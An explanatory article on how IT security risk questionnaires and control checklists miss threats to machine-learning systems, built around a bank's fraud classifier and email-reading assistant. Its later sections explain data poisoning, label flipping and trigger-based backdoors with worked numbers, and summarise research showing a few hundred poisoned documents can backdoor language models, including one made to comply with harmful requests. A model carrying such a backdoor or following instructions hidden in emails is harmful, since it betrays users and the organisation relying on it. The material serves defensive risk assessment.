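# Why IT security risk questionnaires miss threats to machine-learning systems, and what standards bodies have added

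## What is a risk questionnaire, and what is different about machine learning?

A risk questionnaire is a fixed list of questions that an organisation uses to find and rate the security risks of a computer system or supplier. Companies and public agencies complete these questionnaires before putting software into service, auditors use them to check how well an organisation protects its information, and customers send them to vendors before signing a contract. The established questionnaires date from a time when security specialists dealt almost entirely with conventional software, whose behaviour programmers fix by writing rules in code. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its first guide to IT risk assessment in 2002, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published its own method in 2003.

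A machine-learning system gets most of its behaviour from data. Developers run a training procedure on a large set of examples to produce a model, a mathematical function that maps new inputs to outputs. Someone who can influence the examples, or send carefully chosen inputs to the finished model, may be able to change what the system does or extract information from it without breaking into the system. Researchers, companies and standards bodies have been working out which of these attacks the older questionnaires miss and what to add.

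### Basic security terms

Security analysts start from assets, the things of value they want to protect. In ETSI's *Method and pro forma for Threat, Vulnerability, Risk Analysis (TVRA)* (2025), the current edition of the method from 2003, an asset can be equipment, a person, or the information that the equipment stores and handles. A threat is a potential cause of an incident that harms a system or an organisation. ETSI also distinguishes a weakness from a vulnerability. A database server with an unpatched flaw has a weakness, but it has a vulnerability only if an attacker has a practical way to exploit the flaw, for instance because the server is open to the internet.

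Risk combines the likelihood of an attack with the harm it would do. Assessors following NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, the 2012 successor to the 2002 guide, estimate likelihood in steps. For a deliberate attack, they consider the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets, and estimate the chance that the attack begins within a stated period. They then estimate the chance that an attack that has begun causes harm, and combine the two estimates. In TVRA, the analyst assigns numbers to likelihood and impact and multiplies them. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often imprecise because they depend on the quality of the data and the skill of the assessors.

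A control is a technical or organisational measure that reduces a risk, such as a password rule, a backup or a locked server room (ETSI's word is "countermeasure"). According to NIST, most vulnerabilities in information systems result from controls that an organisation either never applied or applied with some weakness. This helps to explain why checklists are so common, since going through a list of known controls is an easy way to find missing or faulty ones. But a checklist only covers controls that somebody has already thought of and written down, and NIST recognises that "emergent vulnerabilities" can arise as technologies and threats change.

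Analysts traditionally describe the harm in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means only authorised people can access the information. Integrity means the information, and the methods for processing it, stay accurate and complete. Availability means authorised users can use the system when they need it.

These are ETSI's definitions, and other standards word integrity differently. In its 2002 guide, NIST defined data integrity as the property that data has not been altered "in an unauthorized manner". If a bank customer falsely reports a genuine payment as fraud, the bank's records become inaccurate, so integrity in ETSI's sense has suffered. But the customer was entitled to file a report, and nobody altered a record without authority, so data integrity is intact under NIST's definition. The difference seldom matters much for conventional software, but it matters a good deal for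 a system that learns its behaviour from such reports.

### Internal threat analysis

An organisation that builds or runs a system can examine it from the inside to work out who could attack it, which parts they could attack and how. Security engineers call this threat modelling, and it is usually done before deployment. The questions used in threat modelling are prompts for people who already know the design.

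The best-known set of prompts is STRIDE, which Microsoft developed and named after the initials of six kinds of threat. Adam Shostack, who helped Microsoft's product teams with their threat modelling, wrote that the company used to ask staff to brainstorm threats and found that brainstorming worked much better with some structure. His chart pairs each kind of threat with the security property it violates.

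| Category | Property violated | What the attacker does | Example from Shostack's chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonates something or someone else | Pretending to be microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifies data or code | Changing a packet as it crosses a network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Claims not to have performed an action | "I didn't send that email" |
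| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposes information to someone without authority to see it | Publishing a list of customers on a website |
| Denial of service | Availability | Denies or degrades service to users | Crashing a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gains capabilities without proper authorisation | A remote internet user running commands |

Integrity, confidentiality and availability are included, along with three properties that concern identity and permission. Authentication is proof that users are who they claim to be, and authorisation is the set of things they may do. Non-repudiation is the ability to prove afterwards that somebody did something. Microsoft gives the example of a buyer who signs for a parcel.

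To apply STRIDE, engineers draw a data-flow diagram showing the system's components and the data that passes between them. In Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, they then go through every element of the diagram and its interactions, looking for threats in each of the six categories and for ways to reduce them. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises splitting up any system that the team cannot cover in two hours, and inviting testers and product owners as well as security staff.

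Microsoft's introduction to its threat-modelling software gives typical questions, such as "How can an attacker change the authentication data?" and "What happens if access is denied to the user profile database?" The guidance for web developers in Mozilla's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools* includes a more specific question under spoofing: "Could an attacker reuse old credentials or sessions?" Engineers supply their own questions within STRIDE's fixed categories, so the result depends on which attacks they can imagine. The categories also steer them towards attacks by people who lack permission. Microsoft's short definitions are "changing data without authorization" for tampering and "seeing data without permission" for information disclosure.

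ETSI's TVRA is more formal. The analyst fills in blank fields on a standard form, starting with assumptions about how people will use the system, followed by assets, threat agents (whoever or whatever carries out a threat), threats, security objectives and detailed requirements. In ETSI's example, the objective is to "ensure that only registered users can access the system", and the matching requirement is that users identify themselves with a username and password before doing anything else.

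Threats in TVRA fall into four groups: interception, manipulation, repudiation and denial of service. Manipulation, the broadest, includes masquerade, forgery, unauthorised access, and the loss or corruption of information. The analyst starts by assuming that every asset has weaknesses, then must check that assumption. After rating the risks, the analyst chooses countermeasures by comparing costs and benefits, then repeats the whole analysis because a countermeasure can introduce new vulnerabilities. A new firewall rule, for example, needs a firewall, which can itself be attacked. The cycle ends when the remaining risk is acceptable or no further countermeasure is available.

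NIST's version relies more on interviews. An appendix to its 2002 guide contains sample questions for staff, such as "How much system downtime can the organization tolerate?" Others concern who the valid users are, where the system stores its information, and what would happen if outsiders saw it. The 2012 edition extended the assessment from single systems to business processes and the whole organisation. ISO/IEC 27005 gives similar guidance to organisations that follow the international ISO/IEC 27000 family of security standards.

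### Control checklists and supplier questionnaires

A control checklist is a list of known protections that an auditor compares with what the organisation has in place. The most widely used is Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. According to the American National Standards Institute's web page *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, the 2022 edition has 93 controls, down from 114 in the 2013 edition. The revision merged 56 controls into 24 and added 11. The controls now fall under four themes: organisational, people, physical and technical.

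The entries are requirements, and the auditor turns them into questions. The first, A.5.1, requires security policies to be "defined, approved by management, published, communicated to and acknowledged by relevant personnel", as worded in LexClawCyber's *ISO 27001:2022*, an unofficial catalogue. An auditor will want to see the policy, the signature and the date of the last review. Such lists are widely used. For instance, the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the companion standard ISO/IEC 27002, which also sets out the controls, as a national standard without deviations.

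The American counterpart is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53. NIST keeps revising it, and a minor release in August 2025 added one control and two enhancements to existing ones. In the same release, NIST (2025) updated SP 800-53A, the companion volume for assessing whether an organisation has implemented the controls.

Customers can rarely inspect a vendor's code or visit its data centre, so they send a questionnaire that the vendor answers about itself. Industry groups publish common questionnaires so that vendors don't have to fill in a different one for every customer. The Cloud Security Alliance maintains the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ), a set of yes-or-no questions for cloud providers, and Shared Assessments maintains the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG). Much of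 their content consists of controls rewritten as questions. For A.5.1, a customer would ask something like "Has your management approved a written information security policy?"

A company can therefore compare ten vendors in an afternoon, which no internal threat analysis would allow. But a "yes" only confirms that a policy or safeguard exists, usually on the vendor's own word, and gives the customer little idea of how somebody might attack the particular product. An internal analysis can go deeper, as far as the engineers' knowledge of the design allows, but two teams analysing the same system may well find different threats.

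### Rules from code and rules from data

To stop fraudulent payments, a bank's programmer could write a rule such as "hold any payment above €1,000 to a payee whom the customer added today". A colleague can read the rule and argue about it, and a tester can check it with payments of €999 and €1,001. The rule stays the same until somebody edits the code, so a bank that controls who may edit the code and records the changes largely controls the rule.

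The bank could instead derive the limit from past cases, such as eight earlier payments to new payees. Payments of €200, €400, €700 and €900 are labelled "legitimate", and payments of €1,200, €1,500, €2,100 and €3,000 are labelled "fraud". The training procedure looks for the limit that sorts them with the fewest errors. Any value between €900 and €1,200 sorts them perfectly, and the procedure picks the midpoint, €1,050. The following week, the labels on the €1,200 and €1,500 payments change to "legitimate", for whatever reason. The best limit now lies between €1,500 and €2,100, so the procedure picks €1,800. The bank would have held a €1,400 payment last week but lets it through today, although nobody has changed the code.

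Practical fraud models weigh many features of a payment at once. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the estimated probability of fraud is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)),

where the x's describe the payment (its amount, the hour, the age of the payee's account) and the weights w, together with the constant b, determine how much each feature counts. Training searches for the weights under which the model gives the recorded labels the highest probability. The code contains the formula and the search procedure, and both can stay the same for years. What separates a good fraud detector from a useless one is the weights, and those come from the data.

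A data-centric system's behaviour depends in this way mainly on its training data. ETSI makes the same point in an annex to the TVRA method, adding that attackers can exploit this dependence in several ways and that datasets are therefore significant assets "with a different type of relationship to other components". ETSI also claims that for a given input "one cannot expect a single, testable expected output". That is too strong for a fraud classifier, which normally returns the same score for the same payment until the bank retrains it. Unlike the hand-written rule, though, the classifier has no specification of what the score should be, so a tester can only compare it with more labelled examples. ETSI more plausibly concludes that small variations in output could hide an attacker's deliberate alteration.

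### The machine-learning pipeline at a bank

Suppose the bank now uses such a classifier. Every week, it retrains the classifier on payments that its own customers have disputed and on a dataset of payments that it buys from an outside company. Merchants send the details of a payment to the classifier through an online interface and receive a fraud score.

The bank also uses an assistant built on a language model, a machine-learning system that produces text in response to text. The assistant reads customers' emails disputing payments, summarises each one and proposes a label, "fraud" or "legitimate", which staff can correct.

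ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) divides the life of a machine-learning system into nine stages and notes where security problems specific to machine learning arise. The table applies the scheme to the bank's classifier, with deployment and results combined in one row.

| Stage | What happens at the bank | Properties at issue, according to ETSI |
|---|---|---|
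| Data acquisition | The bank gathers payment records and disputes, and buys the outside dataset | Integrity |
| Data curation | Staff merge the sources, remove errors and attach labels | Integrity |
| Model design | Developers choose the type of model and the features | Generic issues only |
| Build | Developers write the software or assemble it from existing tools | Generic issues only |
| Training | The procedure adjusts the weights until the errors are few enough | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
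| Testing | Developers try the model on payments that they held back from training | Availability |
| Deployment and results | Merchants send queries and receive scores | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
| Updates | The bank retrains the model on the week's new data | Integrity, availability |

ETSI finds nothing specific to machine learning in the design and build stages, when people make technical choices and write software. Conventional security reviews cover these stages best. The new problems arise when data comes in, when it is used to train the system, and when outsiders use the result. ETSI regards training as the most critical stage because it establishes the system's baseline behaviour.

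Labelling matters more than its place in the table suggests. The classifier uses supervised learning, in which every training example is labelled with the answer treated as correct. (Unsupervised learning, which looks for groups in unlabelled data, doesn't need this step.) At the bank, the labels are based largely on what customers claimed in their disputes, after the assistant and a member of staff have looked at the claim. The payments that developers hold back for testing get their labels from the same source, so the model can reproduce systematic labelling errors and still do well in the test.

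Retraining creates a feedback loop. When the bank stops a payment, the customer has nothing to dispute, so the classifier's decisions this week affect the data the bank trains it on next week.

This system has many more outside contributors than a conventional payment system, and all of them are using it as the bank intended. Customers supply labels, and the data company supplies examples. Merchants can send queries as often as the interface allows, and anyone who has the address can write to the disputes department.

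The system also changes more often than risk assessments are usually repeated. NIST noted in its 2002 guide that US federal agencies usually repeated their assessments at least every three years, and in three years the bank would retrain its classifier about 156 times. In its more demanding 2012 guide, NIST calls the validity of any assessment "bounded in time" and recommends continuous monitoring. ETSI wants analysts to review their conclusions after any change to a system or its surroundings. For machine learning, it adds that they should assess how likely the system's behaviour is to change over time and how this affects the risk. If the bank counted each retraining as a change, it would have to review its analysis every week.

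## Why can a system pass the questionnaire and still be open to attack?

The bank can answer a conventional questionnaire truthfully, with every control in place, and still run a fraud classifier that outsiders can manipulate. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2022), four US academics and a NIST researcher, call it "widely recognized" that risk analysis methods for enterprise software and networks are "no longer very suitable" for machine-learning systems. Those methods rest on six assumptions, which hold fairly well for conventional software:

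- Programmers write the system's behaviour in code that colleagues can review.
- An attacker lacks permission.
- Data has integrity if nobody has altered it since it arrived.
- A vulnerability is a flaw that a patch can remove.
- Confidentiality suffers only when somebody reads or copies the records.
- An assessment holds until the next software release.

Two published questionnaires contain typical questions. The *Cyber Security Model Supplier Assurance Questionnaire Level 3* (2025), which the UK government uses for defence suppliers, has more than 340 questions, none about machine learning, training data or trained models. Oracle (2023) published its answers to version 4.0 of the CAIQ, the common questionnaire for cloud providers. The Cloud Security Alliance now accepts version 4.1 for its public registry, so some wording may have changed. A bank could answer most of the questions in either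 one, although neither is specific to banking.

### Assumptions about code and permission

Code review works for conventional software because the rules are in the code. Oracle answered the CAIQ question on testing new versions by describing static analysis, which searches the source code for mistakes without running it, and dynamic analysis, which runs the product and tests the interfaces that outsiders can reach.

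Changing two labels raised the bank's payment limit from €1,050 to €1,800, but a reviewer comparing the source code before and after would have found no difference.

A reviewer could look at the weights instead. That might work in a logistic model with a dozen features, where a large negative weight on payments to one particular bank would stand out. But in a model with millions of interacting weights, no single weight corresponds to a readable rule.

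Testing the finished classifier can reveal an attacker's backdoor only if the tests include an input that triggers it. Suppose one ordinary payment in a million contains the trigger. The chance that a random test set of 10,000 payments includes at least one such payment is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. Even then, the tester would see one wrong answer among 10,000. A dishonest programmer can also hide a trigger in conventional software, but the condition has to appear in the code, where a colleague may spot it.

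Access control depends on attackers lacking permission. Suppliers answering the UK questionnaire state whether they verify users' identities and whether they follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving users only the access their work requires. These measures stop an intruder with no account and limit what someone can do with a stolen one. But most techniques for attacking machine-learning models require only the ability to submit inputs, which any user has (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, *Threat Modeling for AI*, 2025).

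Least privilege doesn't help much here, because merchants and customers need the access they have, and people can email the disputes department without an account.

People also misuse conventional systems within their permissions. A bank customer could always report a genuine payment as fraud to get the money back, but the damage was limited to that payment. Once the bank trains a classifier on disputes, a group of customers who file false reports can change how the bank treats everyone else's payments, even though none of them can open the training database. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe such cases with finer distinctions than whether an attacker can alter an asset. One is the ability to "contribute" to an asset by adding material, without being able to read or change the rest.

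### What a matching file hash proves

Security staff usually check integrity by looking for unauthorised changes. The UK questionnaire has a question about tools that detect such changes in critical software. The *Software Acquisition Guide* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has one about whether suppliers securely store "integrity verification information for each release".

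That information is typically a cryptographic hash, a short string of fixed length computed from a file of any size. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one.

The company that sells payment data to the bank can compute the hash of its dataset, h = H(D), and send it through a separate channel. When the bank receives a file D′, it computes H(D′) and compares the result with h. If they match, the bank can be practically certain that nobody altered the file on the way. It can repeat the check on its stored copy every week.

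But suppose that 300 fraudulent payments in D were already labeled "legitimate" when the company computed h, perhaps because an employee took a bribe or a merchant lied when supplying the records. H(D′) would still match h on delivery and every week afterwards, because the hash depends only on the characters in the file, not on whether the labels are true. If someone at the bank found and corrected the 300 records, the check would fail.

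Model files have the same problem. A bank that downloads a ready-made language model can confirm that it has the publisher's file, but that file could still contain a backdoor introduced during the publisher's own training. A digital signature adds evidence of who vouches for the file, but it doesn't help if somebody deceived the publisher.

Hashes have this limit for conventional software too, since a publisher can release a malicious program with a valid hash. But an expert can read the program's source code to judge whether the original was harmless. To judge the original dataset, the bank would have to find out which payments were fraudulent, and it can't learn that from the file. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021) accordingly lists cryptographic mechanisms separately from the analysis of datasets and models among the technologies for preserving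 integrity.

### Patches, leaks and the life of an assessment

In the UK questionnaire, suppliers state whether they install vendors' updates for critical and high-risk vulnerabilities within 14 days, and whether they deal with vulnerabilities within 15, 30, 90 or 180 days, depending on severity. These deadlines make sense when a programmer can find the faulty lines of code, fix them and distribute the fix.

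If false disputes have moved the bank's limit to €1,800, there is no faulty code to fix. Reinstalling the software and retraining on the same data gives €1,800 again. The bank has to find the false labels, correct or remove them, retrain the classifier, and check that it hasn't become worse at something else. This takes a few minutes with eight payments, but with millions the bank may never know whether it has found them all.

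Evasion doesn't require bad data. Every imperfect classifier misclassifies some payments, and a fraudster only needs to find one fraudulent payment that it classifies as legitimate and send more like it.

Oracle's *Artificial Intelligence Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v2* (2026), the company's answers to a newer questionnaire on AI, places poisoning and extraction under the ordinary process for fixing vulnerabilities. Oracle delivers all security updates for the applications it covers as patches, automatically "once a fix is available". A patch can contain a retrained model or a stricter limit on queries. But the company first has to find a fix, and a patch cannot undo the copying of a model that someone has already extracted from its answers.

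Questions about confidentiality mostly concern people reading or removing stored records. The UK questionnaire covers disk encryption, as well as measures to stop data leaving by email, through external websites or on removable media. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an attacker can learn about an asset:

- reading all of it
- reading part of it
- inferring its properties from how it is used or from some other visible result
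- observing whether, and how often, a system uses it

Disk encryption keeps a thief from reading a stolen disk, but it doesn't stop someone from using the classifier's answers to learn about its training data. A merchant who studies fraud scores might work out that a particular customer's payment was in that data, without ever seeing a record.

One item in the UK questionnaire comes closer to covering this problem. Suppliers that test whether data can leave their network also state whether the tests cover "authorised and covert channels". The bank's scoring interface is an authorised channel, so a thorough tester could include it. But a tester looking for payment records would see only numbers such as 0.83, which the interface is supposed to return.

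Assessments usually take place at fixed intervals or after software changes. The UK questionnaire sets a standard of a penetration test (in which specialists try to break in) at least every 12 months, and a vulnerability scan at least monthly and after major updates. At the bank, an annual test examines a model that stays in service for one week. For the rest of the year, the bank uses models that nobody has tested in this way.

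The bank could treat each retraining as a formal change. At Oracle, staff who propose a change to the cloud service have to describe it, list the affected systems, and provide plans for testing and reversing it. A colleague then reviews the proposal. For the weekly retraining, the bank's staff would describe the change as "new data", and the reviewer would have to find a way to judge thousands of new payments.

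An assessment can also become outdated while the model stays the same, because people develop new attacks. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (2020) acknowledges that it is hard to predict what types these will be. Conventional software faces new attacks too, but suppliers can monitor the alerts that vendors publish about their own products, whereas nobody will publish an alert about a classifier that the bank trained on its own customers' disputes.

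### Eight questions and the bank's answers

The table applies shortened versions of eight questions to the bank's classifier and assistant. Seven come from the *Cyber Security Model Supplier Assurance Questionnaire Level 3*, which has no question on input validation (checking that incoming data has an acceptable form). The input validation row instead uses a CAIQ question about secure development, because Oracle mentioned data validation in its answer.

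| Question | Why the bank can truthfully answer "yes" | What the control protects | Attack that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access control:** Do you grant access by business need and least privilege? | Merchants can only request scores, and four engineers can open the training database | Other merchants' data, and the labels in the database | A merchant uses permitted queries to build a copy of the classifier |
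| **Encryption:** Do you use full disk encryption where necessary? | The bank encrypts every disk that holds payments or models | The contents of a stolen disk | A merchant infers from the scores whether a payment was in the training data |
| **Input validation:** Do you follow a secure development process? | The interface rejects missing fields, negative amounts and embedded commands | The server, against crashes and intruders' commands | A fraudster shapes a valid payment to get a low score, or an email contains instructions that the assistant follows |
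| **Change management:** Do you have a formal policy for changes? | Two people approve every change to the code and can reverse it | The code, against faulty or malicious edits | False disputes change the classifier at the next retraining |
| **Supplier vetting:** Do you assess the risks of depending on suppliers? | The bank has checked the data company's contract, certificates and security record | The bank's data, against poor security at the supplier | The company delivers, in good faith, records that a dishonest merchant mislabelled |
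| **Patching:** Do you install important security updates within 14 days? | The bank meets the deadline for its servers and software libraries | Systems with known flaws that a vendor has fixed | Fraudsters exploit a type of payment that the classifier gets wrong |
| **Logging:** Do you log events on all relevant systems? | The logs show the time, user, device and network port | The bank's ability to trace a break-in or a misused account | A merchant sends thousands of probing queries that look like normal business |
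| **Backup:** Do you keep secure backups of data? | The bank keeps encrypted copies and regularly tests whether it can restore them | Data, against ransomware, disk failure and deletion | The bank backs up poisoned data and later restores it |

Small additions would make some of these controls more useful. If the bank also logged each merchant's payments and their scores, an analyst could notice a merchant sending thousands of payments that differ by only a euro. If the bank kept dated copies of its training data and models for several years, it could go back to a version from before the poisoning started. But somebody has to think of these attacks before deciding what to log or how long to keep copies.

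### What the classical questions do catch

A machine-learning system still contains a lot of conventional software. *Building Trust in AI Through a Cyber Risk-Based Approach* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, defines an AI system as a software system that relies on a trained model. The software runs on servers and needs accounts and network connections, all of which the older questions cover.

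The bank stores its trained classifier as a file. An intruder who copies that file gets the exact model, which is better than the approximation a merchant could get through queries. Access control and disk encryption make this theft harder. Tools that detect unauthorised changes can reveal that an intruder has replaced the model file or tampered with the server. But the UK question about these tools concerns "web-facing, critical software and firmware", so the bank would have to remember to include the model.

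Least privilege also prevents attacks that could destroy the training data. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which matches security controls to known attack techniques, lists it as a defence against intruders who change cloud storage settings so that the contents are deleted automatically.

Patching matters as well, because developers build models with large software libraries that have ordinary flaws. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, found that vulnerabilities were most prominent in repositories such as TensorFlow, OpenCV and NumPy. Their proposed measures include software updates and cloud security policies alongside defences designed for machine learning.

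Attackers can also reach the model through ordinary flaws. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe a flaw that lets an attacker inject code to alter a model's inputs. The attacker can then add instructions for the model to follow, which can affect other users. A conventional security review that found the flaw would stop this attack, even if the reviewers knew nothing about language models. The bank therefore needs to keep the old questions if it adds new ones.

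### Do open questions already cover everything?

A defender of the existing questionnaires could argue that their open questions already cover every threat. In the UK questionnaire, suppliers state how often they assess the risks to "operations, assets, and individuals" from running their systems and processing data. False disputes, probing queries and hidden instructions in emails all fall under this wording. CISA also asks whether a supplier's programme for managing supply-chain risk covers "attack and risk modeling". On this view, a bank that overlooks data poisoning has done a poor risk assessment, and the questionnaire isn't to blame.

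This argument has considerable merit. Breier and Baldwin note that new types of attack are hard to predict, so any fixed list of machine-learning threats will become incomplete. An open question at least covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

General threat-modeling methods can also work for machine learning. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif et al., 2024) describes earlier research that applied data-flow diagrams and STRIDE to a machine-learning system and matched known threats to its parts. However, that research covered a single invented case, and experts did the matching by hand.

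The argument looks weaker when two employees with different knowledge answer the same open question. An engineer who has read about attacks on machine learning writes that customers could file false disputes, the purchased dataset might contain false labels and merchants could copy the classifier. A network specialist who hasn't read about these attacks works just as carefully and lists ransomware, stolen laptops and a power cut at the data centre. Both can tick "At least annually", the best available answer in the UK questionnaire, so a reader could not tell the two completed forms apart.

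The open question lets the engineer write down what she already knows, but it doesn't alert the network specialist to anything he has missed. Specialists like him may have been common, at least a few years ago. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports that, in interviews with 28 organisations, many security analysts expected the algorithms in popular machine-learning libraries to be secure against manipulation already. Someone who believes this has little reason to mention manipulation when answering an open question.

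von der Assen and colleagues responded to the lack of guidance by building a tool that suggests the threats. Users draw a diagram of their system with symbols for AI-related parts, and the tool searches catalogues of known attacks for threats to each part. Training data from an untrusted source, for example, can lead it to suggest data poisoning. The users then decide which suggestions apply to their system. They still need to understand the system, but they no longer have to think of every attack themselves.

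An open question could reveal more if respondents had to list the threats they have identified, instead of only confirming that they carry out assessments. An informed reader would see from the network specialist's list that he hadn't considered data poisoning. But a purchasing department comparing ten vendors in an afternoon is unlikely to know that poisoning belongs on the list unless the form names it.

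## Which threats to training data and model files are missed?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. Untargeted poisoning makes a model worse overall, while targeted poisoning produces particular mistakes, such as letting through one kind of fraud. The attacker needs only some influence over the examples or their labels. Someone who publishes a ready-made model has much more influence, because they control the whole training procedure and the file that a bank downloads.

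### How false labels move a threshold

Suppose the bank uses a very simple classifier that looks only at the amount of a payment. The training data contains 1,000 legitimate payments averaging €100 and 1,000 fraudulent ones averaging €500. The training procedure sets the limit midway between the two averages:

(100 + 500) / 2 = 300.

The bank holds anything above €300. An attacker then gets 100 more payments into the data, each of €500 and typical of fraud, but labelled "legitimate". The average of the "legitimate" payments rises to

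(1,000 × 100 + 100 × 500) / 1,100 ≈ 136.4,

and the limit rises to (136.4 + 500) / 2 ≈ 318. A fraudulent payment of €310, which the bank would have held before, now goes through. The attacker supplied fewer than 5% of the examples and never touched the code or the 2,000 original records.

An accuracy test might not reveal the poisoning. Suppose the developers have 2,000 correctly labelled test payments, and that five frauds and three legitimate payments among them are between €300 and €318. The clean classifier gets the five frauds right and the three legitimate payments wrong, while the poisoned one does the opposite. The poisoned classifier therefore makes two more errors in 2,000, which lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. A drop that small could easily happen in an ordinary week.

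If the test payments come from the same poisoned source, about one in 21 is a €500 fraud labelled "legitimate". The classifier holds these payments, and the test counts each one as a false alarm. The developers would see accuracy drop by almost five points, but they might respond by raising the limit further.

The attacker can get the same result without adding any payments, by changing the labels of 100 existing frauds, averaging €500, to "legitimate". The two averages are again €136.4 and €500. This requires influence over labelling, for instance through a bribed employee or accomplices who don't dispute fraudulent payments.

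Checking labels can miss poisoned training data, because an attacker can alter the examples and leave their labels unchanged. *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (2025) describes such an attack on deep hashing, a technique that turns images into short codes so that a search system can find similar ones. The attack added noise to some training images. The poisoned models searched about as well as clean models, and sometimes better.

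### Damage to the model as a whole

Untargeted poisoning should be easier to notice than targeted poisoning because it makes the model worse at its normal tasks. But someone can only notice the drop if they know how well the model would have performed when trained on clean data.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the damage by training language models in pairs. Both models in a pair had the same design, amount of text and training schedule, but a share ε of one model's text was corrupted. The researchers compared their perplexity on clean text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. The relative increase,

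Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1,

roughly followed the power law Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where C and a are constants fitted to the results and a isn't a whole number.

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the share of bad data falls. Halder and colleagues prove that a = 2 in the usual case if the training objective changes smoothly with ε, so halving the bad data would cut the damage to a quarter. They also study a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information, and there the exponent can be lower. For one setting of how common such examples are, a is 2/3 when the model grows in proportion to its data, so halving the bad data leaves about 63% of the damage. When data is plentiful, a is 1.5 and about 35% remains. The link from this simplified model to real language models is still a hypothesis.

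The bank couldn't repeat the measurement because it has only one classifier, trained on whatever data arrived that week, and no matching classifier trained on unpoisoned data to compare it with. If the classifier's score falls slightly, the cause could be poisoning, a change in customers' habits or chance.

### Why a backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Suppose the logistic fraud model has a feature, x, that is 1 if the payment reference contains a certain odd phrase and 0 otherwise. Only the attacker's training examples contain the phrase, and they look like frauds but are labelled "legitimate". To fit these examples, the training procedure gives x a large negative weight, say −6.

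For a suspicious payment, the rest of the formula might add up to 3, which gives a fraud probability of 1 / (1 + e^−3), or about 95%. If the payment's reference contains the phrase, the sum is 3 − 6 = −3 and the probability is about 5%. For a payment without the phrase, x is 0, so the weight of −6 adds nothing to the sum. As long as the other weights have barely changed, the model is as accurate as before on the payments that the developers are likely to test.

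Adding clean data dilutes poisoned examples when both affect the same decision. In the simple threshold model, with 10,000 genuine examples in each class instead of 1,000, the same 100 false labels would move the limit only from €300 to about €302. Clean data has much less effect on a trigger phrase that appears only in the poisoned examples, because the training procedure adjusts the weight of x according to the model's errors on payments that contain the phrase, and no clean payment contains it.

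*You Are the Trigger* (2026) dates the first backdoor in a neural network to work by Geigel in 2013. The trigger has usually been a fixed piece of text or a pattern in an image, but researchers have since built backdoors triggered by several short strings scattered through a conversation, and one triggered by fine-tuning the model. Searching the training data for one suspicious phrase would therefore miss some backdoors.

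### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Developers first pretrain a language model, like the one in the bank's assistant, on enormous amounts of text, mostly from the public web. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples to teach it to follow instructions. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the pretraining text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an unrealistic amount.

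In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers). They normally used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, so larger models received proportionally more text.

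The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, which was meant to make the model write nonsense after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. For the two smaller model sizes, the researchers also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained every combination three times, with different random seeds.

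The researchers then tested the models on 300 ordinary text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output. An increase above 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

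Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. Without the trigger, the model still refused such requests and did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned without poison. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been mixed in.

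This is strong evidence that a small percentage isn't a reliable protection, but the hidden behaviour in the experiment was very simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading models. Anthropic also considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. It adds that getting material into a training set was already a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents.

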